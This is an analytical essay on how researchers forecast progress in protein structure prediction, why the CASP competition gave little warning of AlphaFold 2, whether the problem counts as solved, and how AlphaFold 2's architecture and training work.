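AlQuraishi's post also includes an expectation he had never published. He writes that in 2018 he thought getting the details right, with most targets above 90, would take another ten years, until the late 2020s, and that he might even have said it was impossible without physics-based simulation. This is better evidence than most recollections. He had little reason to invent it, since it makes him look more wrong than his published forecast does, and it agrees with what others were writing at the time, such as Adiyaman and McGuffin on refinement. His remembered date also falls within the range of 2022 to 2032 that comes from extending the 2018 trends to a score of 90.

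AlQuraishi also recalled his expectations in the few weeks before he knew the scores, when he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. He assumed that the company had repeated its CASP13 performance and done in two years what he had expected in four, which he took to mean a median score of about 80. The actual median was 12 points higher, so he had underestimated the jump even though he had studied AlphaFold 1 closely and had a strong hint that something unusual had happened.

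Others were more sweeping.

| Source | Recalled expectation | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi | above 90 for most targets in the late 2020s | his own |
| Oxford Protein Informatics Group | several more years of work in many laboratories | the student's own, and "many others" |
| Venki Ramakrishnan, in DeepMind's announcement | decades later | many people in the field |
| *AI revolutions in biology*, an essay | not in our lifetimes | "most of us" |
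| Lupas and colleagues | no one was prepared for it | everyone |

The periods range from several years to a lifetime. Part of the spread may reflect different ideas of the problem, since someone thinking of how proteins fold could say "not in my lifetime" and have no reason to revise it. The longest periods are also attributed to unnamed groups, and claims about what most people thought are hard to check. The Oxford student's recollection is the best supported because the student had acted on the belief that years of work remained, choosing structure prediction as a doctoral subject. Within days of the result, the student wrote that a change of topic might now be necessary.

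Hindsight can distort these accounts in either direction. People often come to think that they saw a result coming, and AlQuraishi's admirers on Twitter thought that he had. Scientists also have reasons to overstate their surprise, since telling a reporter that the result came decades early praises the winners and is more likely to be quoted than saying that it came a few years early. DeepMind chose the comments in its announcement. Lupas and colleagues wrote their "no one" as assessors, after seeing the result, and it cannot include DeepMind's staff, who had seen large gains well before the competition. All these accounts support the claim that the result surprised the field, but the published forecasts and the trend lines are safer guides to how early it came. They suggest somewhere between two and twelve years.

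### Was the problem "solved"?

CASP announced in a press release on 30 November 2020 that artificial intelligence had provided a solution to the challenge. It explained in a footnote that AlphaFold 2 had scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets and that these were single proteins or domains, not complexes. John Moult repeated at the close of the conference that the problem was solved for single chains. Some of the assessors were warier, and Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2020) put "solve" in quotation marks in *3D assessment*, their slides on the hard targets.

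Four days after the press release, the crystallographer Helliwell called the result a breakthrough in predicting folds but argued that the folded course of the chain was only part of the structure. Several of his objections concerned what AlphaFold 2 could not do:

- About a third of all proteins bind metals, and no program could predict which metal binds where. The same went for the many other small molecules that proteins bind, on which drug design depends.
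- Proteins move as they work, so a protein with one fold does not have one structure.
- Proteins with several domains lay outside the achievement.
- A user with a new protein had no experimental structure to compare the prediction with, and so no way to know how good it was.

The evidence is against him on the last point. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.91 out of 1 for AlphaFold 2's estimates of its own errors. He was partly right about proteins with several domains. AlphaFold 2 scored 93 on a bacterial enzyme with two difficult domains, but on a target with four domains joined by flexible loops, each domain scored above 80 on GDT_HA and the whole chain only 52. His points about metals and movement still hold, although AlphaFold 2 did reproduce the shape of some metal-binding sites without the metal. The experimentalists who supplied the targets had similar concerns.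 They were impressed by the models of single chains, but *Target highlights in CASP14* describes loops as still needing improvement and complexes as a remaining challenge. In some complexes, AlphaFold 2 or another method got the separate parts right but their arrangement wrong.

Helliwell's deeper complaint was about precision, which he wanted judged atom by atom instead of by a single threshold. The CASP side replied that the experimental structures had errors too. Osnat Herzberg's group noticed that AlphaFold 2's model of one target had a proline, an amino acid that can take two forms, in a different form from their own structure. They checked their data and found that the model was right. In a protein from the new coronavirus, AlphaFold 2 placed a loop of about 30 residues quite differently from the crystal structure, and the Oxford student at first counted this as a failure. A second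 experimental structure then appeared with the loop much closer to the prediction. Even the T1100 structure that the Tübingen laboratory submitted was flawed, with a less regular backbone than most models of it, by a measure that Pereira and colleagues devised.

Such cases show that the model is not always wrong when it disagrees with an experiment. But it took experimental data to find out which was right in each case, so they don't show that a model can replace an experiment. AlQuraishi, who thinks crystal structures are often poor guides to a protein's shape in the cell, also cautions that AlphaFold 2 learned mostly from crystal structures, so it is more accurate to say that it predicts crystal structures than that it predicts a protein's most stable state.

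Other critics argued that a program that needs the sequences of related proteins has not solved the original problem, because a protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues answer that the accuracy of the best CASP14 models on free modelling targets did not fall when there were fewer related sequences, although it had at CASP12 and CASP13. DeepMind's larger tests did find that accuracy depended on the number of sequences when there were fewer than about 30, but some models were highly accurate even with a single sequence. The organisers conclude that the method works from single sequences if the overall fold is enough. AlQuraishi agrees with them that the problem is solved but says that AlphaFold 2 does not work from single sequences. CASP14 did not test single-sequence prediction separately, so it did not settle his 2018 estimate that this problem could take 20 years.

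Critics also said that a solution should explain how proteins fold. The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Lupas and colleagues regard the objection as semantic, but they write that AlphaFold 2 does not address the folding path, how a protein responds to changing conditions or which partners it binds, and they call it a first step towards those goals.

AlQuraishi tried to define "solved" without relying on a score. He suggests that a problem is scientific as long as nobody knows whether it can be solved, and becomes engineering once competent people know which pieces they need, even if much work remains. By that standard, he thought single chains were solved and most of the remaining cases, including complexes, were engineering, with only the folding process still a scientific problem. The definition explains why he missed the date, since he was estimating how long a solution would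 take before anyone knew how to reach one. His classification of the remaining cases also relies on his judgement that known methods would work on them, which was itself a forecast in December 2020.

How wrong the forecasts look depends on the definition of "solved". If it means the right overall fold, the organisers had already come close to declaring the problem solved in 2019, and AlphaFold 2 was no surprise. If it means a score above 90 for most targets, the result came several years before the date AlQuraishi remembered forecasting and before most of the trend lines projected it. If it means 95, the level at which AlQuraishi and Lupas and colleagues place experimental accuracy, AlphaFold 2 had not solved the problem, since its median was 92.4 and fewer than half of its models can have scored that high.

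## Why CASP gave so little warning

In 2019, almost everything outsiders knew about the pace of structure prediction came from CASP, which had published the results of thirteen rounds of blind tests. AlQuraishi had studied those results as closely as anyone, but the score his forecast implied for 2020 was about 16 points too low on the hardest targets.

### Different targets in every round

CASP cannot use a target twice, because its structure becomes public after the round. A higher score may therefore mean better methods or easier targets. To separate the two, the organisers estimate each target's difficulty from the closest protein of known structure. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* describes the usual calculation. The organisers rank the targets by how much of the chain that protein covers, rank them again by the share of identical residues, and average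 the two ranks. A target that comes 80th out of 100 for coverage and 60th for identity, counting from the easiest, has a difficulty of 70. The trend lines show the best score for each target against difficulty, so readers can compare targets of similar difficulty from different years.

The organisers' scale of target difficulty worked well while predictors mostly copied templates. Once they relied on co-evolution, a target's difficulty also depended on how many related sequences were known, which the scale leaves out. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi notes that even co-evolution methods that had not changed since CASP12 did better at CASP13, apparently because the sequence databases had grown. The targets had become easier for those methods, although the scale showed hardly any change in the free modelling targets.

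By 2020 the scale fitted even less well. For one CASP14 target, the best template shared only 9.8% of its residues and covered 71% of the chain. Yet AlphaFold 2 produced a model of this target that was more useful for solving a crystal structure than any other model the molecular replacement assessors tested. The organisers also sort targets into classes such as easy and hard, partly by how well predictors did on them, and these labels can be just as misleading. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* lists an "easy" target of 649 residues for which only two models scored above 70, and a "hard" one of 207 residues for which 83 did. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, an assessment of CASP15 (2022), reports that new tools had again changed what makes a target difficult.

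Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, explain that assessors are less likely to split a protein into separately scored targets if some group has placed its parts correctly relative to each other. As predictors improve, targets therefore tend to become larger and more complex, which hides some of the improvement. A single score can also be arbitrary. One CASP13 target closes up when it binds another molecule, and the databank held templates for both the open and the closed form, so a model's GDT_TS depended mainly on which template the predictor happened to choose.

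Chance also made the trend before 2020 hard to read, because each round has so few hard targets, with 31 in free modelling at CASP13 and 23 at CASP14. If a group's scores on such targets typically vary by 20 points around their average, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is √(20²/31 + 20²/23), or about 5.5 points. A normal gain of about 10 points is less than twice that, so a forecaster could not tell from two or three such gains whether progress was speeding up. AlphaFold 2's gain of nearly 30 points over AlphaFold 1 is more than five times the standard error, so uneven targets cannot explain it, especially as the 2020 targets were harder.

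A better check is to run one unchanged program on the targets of both rounds and see how much its score changes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* later took a similar approach, using ColabFold, a public tool based on AlphaFold, to compare the targets of CASP15 with those of CASP16 (2024). But ColabFold had newer databases and network parameters for CASP16, so it was not a constant measure of difficulty.

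### One line for a hundred groups

The organisers' best-known chart has one line for each round, fitted through the best model that any group submitted for each target, so it does not show how far the leading group is ahead of the others. If one of five groups scored 85 on every target and the other four scored 55, the line would be at 85 and the leader would be 30 points ahead. The line would also be at 85 if each group scored 85 on a different fifth of the targets and 55 on the rest, but every group would then average 61.

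The best score at each CASP also tends to rise when more groups take part, because the best of many attempts usually beats the best of a few. CASP1 had 35 groups and CASP7 had 253. If their models had differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 253 would have scored about 7 points more than the best of 35. Groups do not work independently, so the true effect was probably smaller. The effect hardly matters between CASP13 and CASP14, which had 98 and 97 research groups.

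At CASP13 the field lay somewhere between the two imagined versions. Other groups had the best model for some of the hard targets, but AlphaFold 1's average lead was unusually large. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also plotted the average of the six best groups, which improved less, but they put that chart in the supplement. Two years later the gap was too large to leave in a supplement. In *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, their slides for the first day of the conference, Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020) drew the trend line with and without the top group and attributed the gain "mostly" to that group. The figures for the cryo-EM targets suggest the same. For five of the 13 single-domain targets, exactly five models scored above 70, and a group may submit at most five.

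AlQuraishi's chart of the best and second-best groups was the most useful one available in 2018. AlphaFold 1 averaged about 58 on hard targets, while the second group improved at the usual rate and reached about 50. Forecasters could see DeepMind's lead of about eight points, but the company had entered only once, so they had no record of how such a lead develops. It might have stayed the same, shrunk as other groups copied the method, or grown. By CASP14 it had grown to roughly 25 to 35 points.

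History was little guide either, since AlQuraishi thought that a new team as good as the best existing ones appeared perhaps once a decade. He did note that a DeepMind team of about ten had beaten dozens of academic groups at its first attempt. Those groups had perhaps a few hundred researchers in all and had worked on the problem for decades. He took this as evidence of how inefficiently academic science is organised. It was also a reason, apart from the scores, to doubt that the academic groups' past pace could predict DeepMind's, but he did not use it in his forecast.

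### Two years between results

Recognising an acceleration takes at least three results, enough to compare two gains, and a fourth to check that the change was not a fluke. By 2019 only three rounds had taken place since co-evolution methods began to work, and DeepMind had taken part in one of them. A breakthrough made soon after a summer deadline might not appear in a CASP score for more than two years. DeepMind's large gains probably went unseen for about a year.

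AlQuraishi thought the long interval between CASP rounds slowed the research as well as the reporting. Academic groups kept new methods from their rivals until a round was over, so they had to rediscover what others already knew. Machine learning groups could be just as secretive while they worked, but they usually published within months. He wanted to keep CASP as the final test but accept faster publication between rounds, provided researchers released their code and kept their test proteins well separated from their training proteins. CASP's secrecy dated from a time when few people understood how to separate them.

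This was a participant's view, and AlQuraishi had an interest in the remedy because he had built ProteinNet, a public dataset for such tests. Other groups' behaviour only partly supports him. Jinbo Xu released his preprint on distance prediction a few weeks before the CASP13 results, too late for rivals to use it in that round. But Baker's laboratory published trRosetta in January 2020, in good time for CASP14. Pearce and Zhang credit trRosetta with popularising the prediction of residue orientations, and many of the top groups at CASP14 used it. How quickly others adopted the idea suggests that AlQuraishi was right about the benefits of sharing.

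Secrecy among academics explains little of the surprise. Even if every university group had published its methods each month, outsiders would still have known nothing about AlphaFold 2. More sharing might have narrowed AlphaFold 2's lead by raising the second-best score.

CAMEO, the continuous test, avoids the long wait. Each week it sends automatic servers the sequences of structures that the databank is about to release, and it scores their predictions. It can also supply many more proteins than CASP. *Deducing high-accuracy protein contact-maps from a triplet of coevolutionary matrices*, which describes the contact predictor TripletRes, uses 195 targets that CAMEO had classed as hard, but only 50 free modelling domains from CASP11 and CASP12 together. With 195 targets and the same spread of 20 points, the standard error of a group's average would be 1.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the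 31 free modelling targets of CASP13.

CAMEO's targets are whatever the databank releases, and they are on average easier to predict than CASP's. A forecaster could have used only the hard CAMEO targets to get a good running estimate of how well the public servers performed. But DeepMind had no public server and entered no automatic server even at CASP14, so CAMEO could not have given warning of AlphaFold 2.

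### Contact precision

Contact precision rose sharply at CASP12 and CASP13, and the structures improved with it. For a while it seemed to be CASP's best early indicator of progress. At CASP14 it barely rose, while the accuracy of the best structures improved greatly. Pearce and Zhang put the precision of the best contact predictor at 74.4% in 2018 and 75.1% in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 almost certainly did not enter the contact prediction category. *Assessing the accuracy of contact and distance predictions in CASP14* (Ruiz-Serra, Pontes and colleagues, 2021) covers 60 groups and names the Chinese company Tencent and Zhang's laboratory, but not AlphaFold 2, among the leaders. Contacts read off AlphaFold 2's models would have beaten all of them. The clearest example is ORF8, a protein of the new coronavirus with few known relatives. The best contact prediction got 13% of its most confident contacts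 right, while AlphaFold 2's model scored 87 on GDT_TS.

The other groups had also improved more than the flat figure suggests.

| Contact precision | CASP13 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor, from Pearce and Zhang | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Average of the top five groups, free modelling targets | 65% | 64% |
| Average of the top five groups, free modelling and borderline targets | 64% | 74% |
| Best prediction for each free modelling target, averaged | 50% | 55% |
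| The same, targets with very few related sequences | 29% | 38% |
| The same, all other free modelling targets | 52% | 61% |

All rows except the first come from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, and the last three apparently use a longer list of contacts than the usual L/5, which lowers the percentages. They show a gain of nine points both for targets with very few related sequences and for the rest, but a gain of only five points overall, because the share of free modelling targets with very few related sequences rose from about 10% in 2018 to about 30% in 2020. With the 2018 mix, the 2020 average would have been 0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 61, or about 59%, so the harder mix lowered the overall gain by roughly four points. Lepore and Valencia (2020) had already suspected something similar, and their conference slides described an "apparent" lack of progress. They added that the types of local structure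 differed between the two rounds. The 2020 targets contained fewer beta strands, which are extended stretches of chain that lie side by side, and predictors find contacts between strands much more easily than contacts between helices.

At least one low score may have been due to an inaccurate experimental structure. The best contact prediction for the target T1029 was only 20% correct, although the protein had plenty of known relatives. But T1029's published NMR structure fits the raw measurements less well than the best models do, so some of the contacts counted as wrong may have been right.

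Contact precision had failed to show DeepMind's lead in 2018 as well. On 43 hard domains, a table in *A-Prot*, a paper on a later method, gives AlphaFold 1 a precision of 74.2% and Xu's RaptorX 74.4%. On longer lists of contacts, AlphaFold 1 was ahead by less than two points. The table takes its figures from *DeepDist*, which had copied them from the groups' own papers, so no independent assessor had checked the comparison. But the two systems appear to have found contacts about equally well and still produced structures of very different quality. AlphaFold 1 gained its advantage from the distances it predicted. CASP did not score distances until 2020, so there were no earlier scores to compare with.

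The flat 2020 figure for contact prediction came out at the same time as the structures, so it misled nobody beforehand. The risk was in assuming that every successful method had to improve contact prediction. Some researchers still assumed this after CASP14. *DISTEVAL*, a paper on a tool for scoring predicted distances, describes accurate contacts and distances as the agreed key to further progress and the input from which programs build a structure.

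### Refinement

Refinement was supposed to bring rough models to experimental accuracy, so before CASP14 people looked at its progress to forecast when that would happen. Its results were discouraging from the start. In *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category*, Nugent, Cozzetto and Jones (2014) assessed entrants' refinements of 27 starting models. Fewer than 22% of the submissions had a better GDT_HA than the model they started from. Of the 36 groups that attempted most of the targets, five did better than if they had returned the starting models unchanged, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The largest gains were about 10 points, on starting models that averaged less than 60. Every submission remained closer to its starting model than to the true structure.

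The best group improved the backbone of almost 90% of its targets, which was encouraging. But Nugent and colleagues expected this last stage to be "at least several orders of magnitude harder" than template-based modelling, and asked for patience. Five years later Adiyaman and McGuffin wrote that refinement in CASP was still not consistent. They added that it worked better on ordinary models from prediction servers than on those that CASP selected, which had often been through some refinement already.

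The CASP organisers described a Red Queen problem in the refinement category, which measured how much predictors improved a starting model. The name comes from the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Suppose that one year the starting models average 55 on GDT_HA and refinement adds three points. Predictors then build that refinement step into their ordinary programs, so two years later the starting models average 58. If a better refinement method again adds three points, the final models average 61 instead of 58, but the measured gain is the same as before. In their overview of CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues warned that such scores might not be very useful for measuring how well refinement performs. They noted that the methods were by then correcting larger errors, such as a helix 7.5 ångströms out of place.

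When Kryshtafovych and colleagues reviewed CASP14, refinement seemed to have stalled. Only four methods improved the starting models on average, and none improved many more than half of them. A forecaster who judged by refinement would have expected experimental accuracy to be many years away. But slow progress in refinement was no guide to how soon another approach would succeed. CASP had encouraged the mistake, because the organisers had created the refinement category believing there was no other way to reach experimental accuracy.

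### The score and its readers

CASP did record the acceleration before AlphaFold 2, both in contact precision and in the trend line for the hardest targets. Croll and colleagues found the same change in template-based modelling, where the GDT_TS of the best models had seemed to stall around CASP11 and then rose substantially at both CASP12 and CASP13. Separate assessors thus found the change in two categories at about the same time. By 2019, the public record contradicted any expectation of a flat trend.

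CASP also made people believe the result immediately. AlQuraishi had written that AlphaFold 1's scores would have been much less convincing outside CASP, and this was even more true of DeepMind's larger claim in 2020. If the company had reported a median of 92 on proteins it had chosen itself, other researchers would have suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, as the assessors did for a while even with a blind test. CASP14 was also the first round in which experimentalists used submitted models to help solve target structures, which tested the models' accuracy without relying on GDT_TS.

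CASP gave little warning partly because of its score, GDT_TS, which was designed when getting most of the chain roughly right was an achievement. Croll and colleagues describe the traditional measures as "somewhat lenient" for that reason. When they scored the CASP13 models on chain angles and on usefulness for solving crystal structures, the results agreed poorly with the usual scores. A rising GDT_TS was therefore weak evidence about when models would become accurate enough to use. Changing targets and the two-year gap between rounds also made the trend uncertain, and readers could not have fully corrected for that.

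Readers also made mistakes of their own. The refinement warning and the second-best curve had both been published by the end of 2019, and AlQuraishi had heavily hedged his own trend estimate. Given these cautions, readers should have forecast a wide range of possible scores for 2020, with separate estimates for DeepMind and for everyone else. Instead, AlQuraishi, who knew the problems best, published a single trend, and most others gave no figures.

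A forecast with a wide range would probably still have treated a score near 90 as unlikely, since earlier CASP scores gave no reason to expect a gain of nearly 30 points in one round. DeepMind had evidence of such a gain, but CASP entrants do not have to report their progress between rounds.

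## What AlphaFold 2 changed, and which assumptions it overturned

At the CASP14 conference, DeepMind only outlined how AlphaFold 2 worked. AlQuraishi complained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". DeepMind released the full description and the code in July 2021 with *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. AlphaFold 2 shared little with AlphaFold 1 beyond its starting point, an alignment of related sequences. It also got around three obstacles that had made forecasters cautious: the slow supply of new structures, the shortage of related sequences for many proteins, and the amount of computation needed to simulate physical forces.

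### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 1 worked mainly from statistics about pairs of positions in the alignment, while AlphaFold 2 works on the aligned sequences themselves. It turns them into a table of numbers with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, and sets up a second table with an entry for each pair of residues. If the databank holds structures of related proteins, their geometry also goes into the pair table. AlphaFold 1 used no such templates. DeepMind tuned its database searches to miss as few relatives as possible, so the alignments probably include some unrelated sequences. Because the sequences stay separate, the network can learn which ones to ignore. AlQuraishi also thought the network might pick up patterns involving three or more residues, which pair statistics leave out.

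Both tables then pass through 48 blocks of a design that DeepMind calls the Evoformer. Each block relies on attention, a technique from language processing. The network calculates how relevant each item is to every other item, and updates each one with a weighted average of the rest. In simplified form, the weight that residue i gives to residue j in the same sequence is

w_ij = exp(s_ij + b_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik + b_ik)

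Here s_ij measures how well the information about the two residues matches, and b_ij comes from the pair table. If a residue has three candidates with equal values of s, each gets a weight of one third without the pair table. If the pair table adds 2 for a candidate that probably lies nearby, that candidate's weight rises to e² / (e² + 2), or 79%. A provisional guess about the protein's shape therefore affects how the network processes the alignment.

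Each block also updates the pair table from the alignment. For every two columns, it multiplies the numbers that describe the two residues in each sequence and sums the products over all sequences. The result resembles the co-variation statistics of the 1990s, except that the network learns what to measure and recalculates it in every block, whereas AlphaFold 1 calculated its couplings once, at the start. Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021), a commentary by the Oxford student who had reported on the CASP14 conference, gives an example of the exchange between the alignment and the pair table. A correlation in the alignment suggests that residues A and B touch. If they do, C and D are probably close together too, and the network can check the alignment for a correlation between them.

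The entries in the pair table also have to be geometrically consistent. If A lies 5 ångströms from B, and B lies 6 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 1 predicted distances that could contradict one another, and the folding step had to find the best compromise. In AlphaFold 2, each block updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A–B and B–C, for every possible B, but no rule forces the result to be consistent. AlQuraishi's *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), a commentary he wrote after reviewing DeepMind's paper, contrasts the many groups, including his own, that had tried to impose the geometry mathematically with DeepMind, which arranged the network so that the geometry was easy to learn.

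The last stage, the structure module, produces the positions of the atoms. It treats each residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms that can move and turn independently of its neighbours. All the triangles start at the same point and face the same way. Over eight rounds, a form of attention that uses their three-dimensional positions moves them into place, and small networks then predict the angles of the side chains. The attention gives the same result however the protein is turned. The chain often breaks while the triangles move, which allows the network to correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. AlphaFold 1 kept the chain intact and searched for its best shape by gradient descent, a step that AlphaFold 2 does not have.

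The network then feeds its results back to the beginning and repeats the calculation three times, a process DeepMind calls recycling. To see how a structure develops, DeepMind trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein over the four passes. For LmrP, a transport protein with thousands of known relatives, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the coronavirus protein with few relatives, the network kept rearranging helices and strands through nearly all the blocks.

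DeepMind trained AlphaFold 1's network to predict distances and never corrected it for errors in the finished structure. It trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, which means that errors in the final atoms lead to adjustments in every part of the network. The main measure of error is

error = average over all i and j of min( |x_ij − t_ij| , c )

Here x_ij is the position of atom j in the model as viewed from residue i, t_ij is its position in the experimental structure viewed from the same residue, and c is a cap on large errors. This measure penalizes residues that face the wrong way. If one residue is turned by 10 degrees, an atom 20 ångströms away appears about 3.5 ångströms out of place when viewed from that residue, even if both residues are in the right positions. The network also learns several side tasks, such as predicting distances, estimating its own errors and filling in residues that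 DeepMind hid at random in the alignment.

### Removing one part at a time

DeepMind retrained the network without individual components and tested each version on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 newer protein chains with little help from templates. It published the results as a chart, which AlQuraishi discusses in his commentary. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) reports further tests of the same design and describes an open copy of AlphaFold 2 that AlQuraishi's group built with others. In the table, the rows on three-dimensional attention and recycling follow AlQuraishi's reading of the chart, the row on templates comes from *OpenFold*, and the rest come from the text of DeepMind's paper.

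| Part removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| BFD, a database of 2.2 billion sequences | 0.4 GDT points lower |
| MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples | 0.7 GDT points lower |
| Both databases | 6.1 GDT points lower |
| Repeated runs on different samples of the alignment | little or none |
| Final adjustment with a physical force field | none |
| One of the two triangle operations | still highly accurate, but less so than with both |
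| Templates | minimal, unless the protein has few or no known relatives |
| Three-dimensional attention | almost none |
| Recycling | almost none, though others disagree |
| Three-dimensional attention and recycling together | considerable loss |

How much recycling contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy is unresolved. DeepMind reported in its paper that the contribution was marked, while AlQuraishi judged that removing recycling hardly changed accuracy as long as the three-dimensional attention was kept. A reader of his commentary replied that the chart showed a large drop.

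No single part explains the gain, and testing parts one at a time understates what they contribute. Removing the two databases separately lowers the score by a total of 1.1 points, but removing both together lowers it by 6.1, because each makes up for the absence of the other. The three-dimensional attention and recycling overlap in a similar way, since both improve an existing structure. A part that the full network can do without might still add a great deal to a simpler system. The tests also compare AlphaFold 2 only with reduced versions of itself, so they can't show how much each change contributed to the gain over AlphaFold 1.

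AlQuraishi estimated that DeepMind's paper contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine learning papers. Many of its ideas had precedents or parallels elsewhere. Attention came from language processing, recycling resembled methods in computer vision, and a team at Facebook developed a similar network for alignments at about the same time. AlQuraishi's own RGN had already predicted structure from sequence with one trained network. But the results of such ideas up to 2019 gave little sign of what they could achieve together.

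### Too few known structures?

In 2018 AlQuraishi doubted that the trend would continue without new concepts, partly because experimentalists were not producing structures any faster. AlphaFold 2 did not depend on faster production. DeepMind trained it on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018, the same spring that CASP13 began. Newer structures served only as templates, so they can explain very little of the gain.

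DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on proteins of unknown structure. It trained a first version of the network on the databank, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 varied sequences, and kept the high-confidence parts. It then trained a new network from scratch, with three quarters of the examples coming from these predictions and one quarter from experimental structures. DeepMind made the task harder by cropping the proteins and thinning out their alignments, so the new network could not simply reproduce the old one's predictions. This procedure, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably.

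Ahdritz and colleagues tested how many structures AlphaFold 2's design needs for training. They trained OpenFold on a full set of about 132,000 different experimental chains, plus predicted structures, and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Then they trained it repeatedly on much smaller sets, without self-distillation and for a much shorter time. The scores below are lDDT, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a predicted structure reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. They are for nearly 200 recent targets from CAMEO, the continuous test.

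| Training set | Number of chains | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| All experimental structures, short training | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | above 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10% of the available fold types | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of the available fold types | about 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Proteins made mostly of helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Proteins made mostly of strands | 21,100 | 0.71 |

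OpenFold trained on less than 8% of the chains scored within about two points, on a hundred-point scale, of OpenFold trained on all of them. Variety mattered more than number, since a network trained on 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. Even so, a network trained almost entirely on helices predicted roughly where strands should go, although it placed their atoms too imprecisely for a standard program to recognise them as strands. Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns mostly from local patterns, which recur in many folds.

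Ahdritz and colleagues also report that OpenFold, trained on their smallest set of 1,000 chains, scored 0.64, above AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 at CASP13. They conclude that the new design needs a hundredth of the data. The hundredfold figure is too high to take literally. OpenFold was scored on CAMEO targets, which are on average easier than CASP's. Ahdritz and colleagues also count more than 100,000 chains in AlphaFold 1's training set, but DeepMind reported training it on 29,427 domains, which would make the ratio about 30. A fair test would run both systems on the same proteins with the same sequence databases.

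The experiments show that a shortage of known structures did not hold accuracy back in 2018. But OpenFold's small training sets still came with full alignments, which Ahdritz and colleagues point out contain a good deal of structural information. Because the design learns to predict a structure from an alignment, the results don't show how much data it would need for molecules without such alignments.

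### How many related sequences?

DeepMind found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially only when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 brought small gains. Kuhlman and Bradley had cited a rule that required about 900. The CASP13 organisers had already expected a few dozen to be enough to predict the overall fold. AlphaFold 2 therefore needed about as many sequences as the organisers expected, but produced far more accurate models from them.

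DeepMind's explanation is that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape, and can then refine the details largely without it. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that fits this explanation. The team tried to predict a second shape for LmrP, a transport protein that opens alternately towards the inside and the outside of the cell. They gave the network only templates in the second shape, but with 5,702 sequences in the alignment, the templates had little effect. When they removed the alignment, the prediction followed the templates. Putting back the top 30 sequences gave a good model of the second shape.

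Proteins with fewer relatives remained difficult. For ORF8, the first search found 19 sequences, and the network gave its model a low confidence score. The team searched more databases, which raised the number to 24, and built an experimental version of the network that could produce different models of the same protein. They ran it repeatedly and chose among the models mainly by the network's confidence scores. The best model was highly accurate, but ORF8 was only one protein and had received special attention.

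The Oxford student tried Top7, a designed protein with fewer than ten sequences in its alignment, and withheld all templates published after 2010. The predicted structure had a TM-score of 0.58 and an average error of 3.5 ångströms over all atoms, so it had the right fold but the wrong details. The student called the test highly unrigorous. The network also trains on a side task, filling in hidden residues, which AlQuraishi notes is critical when a protein has few related sequences but useless when its own sequence is the only one. AlphaFold 2's design therefore does little for single-sequence prediction.

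### Physical simulation and human judgement

After AlphaFold 2, the assumption that experimental accuracy would require molecular dynamics looked the weakest of the three. AlphaFold 2's only explicit physical calculation is a small adjustment after the network has finished, which repairs broken bonds and overlapping atoms but does not raise the predicted structure's score. DeepMind also notes that the network forms hydrogen bonds correctly although its training does not score them.

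However, the network may have learned some physics from examples. Other researchers later gave it candidate structures as templates, without any related sequences, and found that its output could be used to tell real structures from false ones. They suggested it had learned something like an energy function. If so, most of its accuracy does not depend on that ability. Ahdritz and colleagues report that brief training raised OpenFold's lDDT above 0.8 but did not produce the ability.

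DeepMind describes AlphaFold 2 as combining the physical and evolutionary approaches, because knowledge of geometry and of proteins shaped the network's design. This is relevant to a suggestion Lupas and colleagues made before the method was published, that end-to-end training succeeded partly because it eliminated human bias. They also asked whether the problem had been too hard for the human mind, arguing that brains are poorly suited to analysing the non-linear correlations in the data.

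AlphaFold 2 removed several choices that predictors used to make by hand, such as which statistics to take from the alignment, how to turn distances into an energy, and how to search for the best shape. Lupas and colleagues are probably right that those choices had reduced accuracy. But its designers still decided that information should flow around triangles of residues, that each residue should be a rigid body, and that the answer should not depend on how the protein is turned. They used their knowledge of proteins to make the right answer easier to learn, and left the intermediate steps to training. This account fits the published design better than the broader claim that the problem was beyond human understanding.

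### Compute, engineering and ideas

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's machine learning chips, which it estimated were equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. Self-distillation required training another network before the final one, and DeepMind used five versions of the final network for each prediction. AlQuraishi considered this a lot of computing by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem.

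OpenFold's training records show that most of the accuracy came from the design, while the amount of computing helped with the details. A complete training run took about 50,000 GPU hours, compared with about 1,000 hours on older hardware for a single AlphaFold 1 network. But OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 hours and 95% after 2,500. A laboratory with eight GPUs could have completed the first 1,500 hours in about eight days, if it had known the design. The remaining hours raised the lDDT from just above 0.8 to 0.9, a gain that matters for experimental accuracy.

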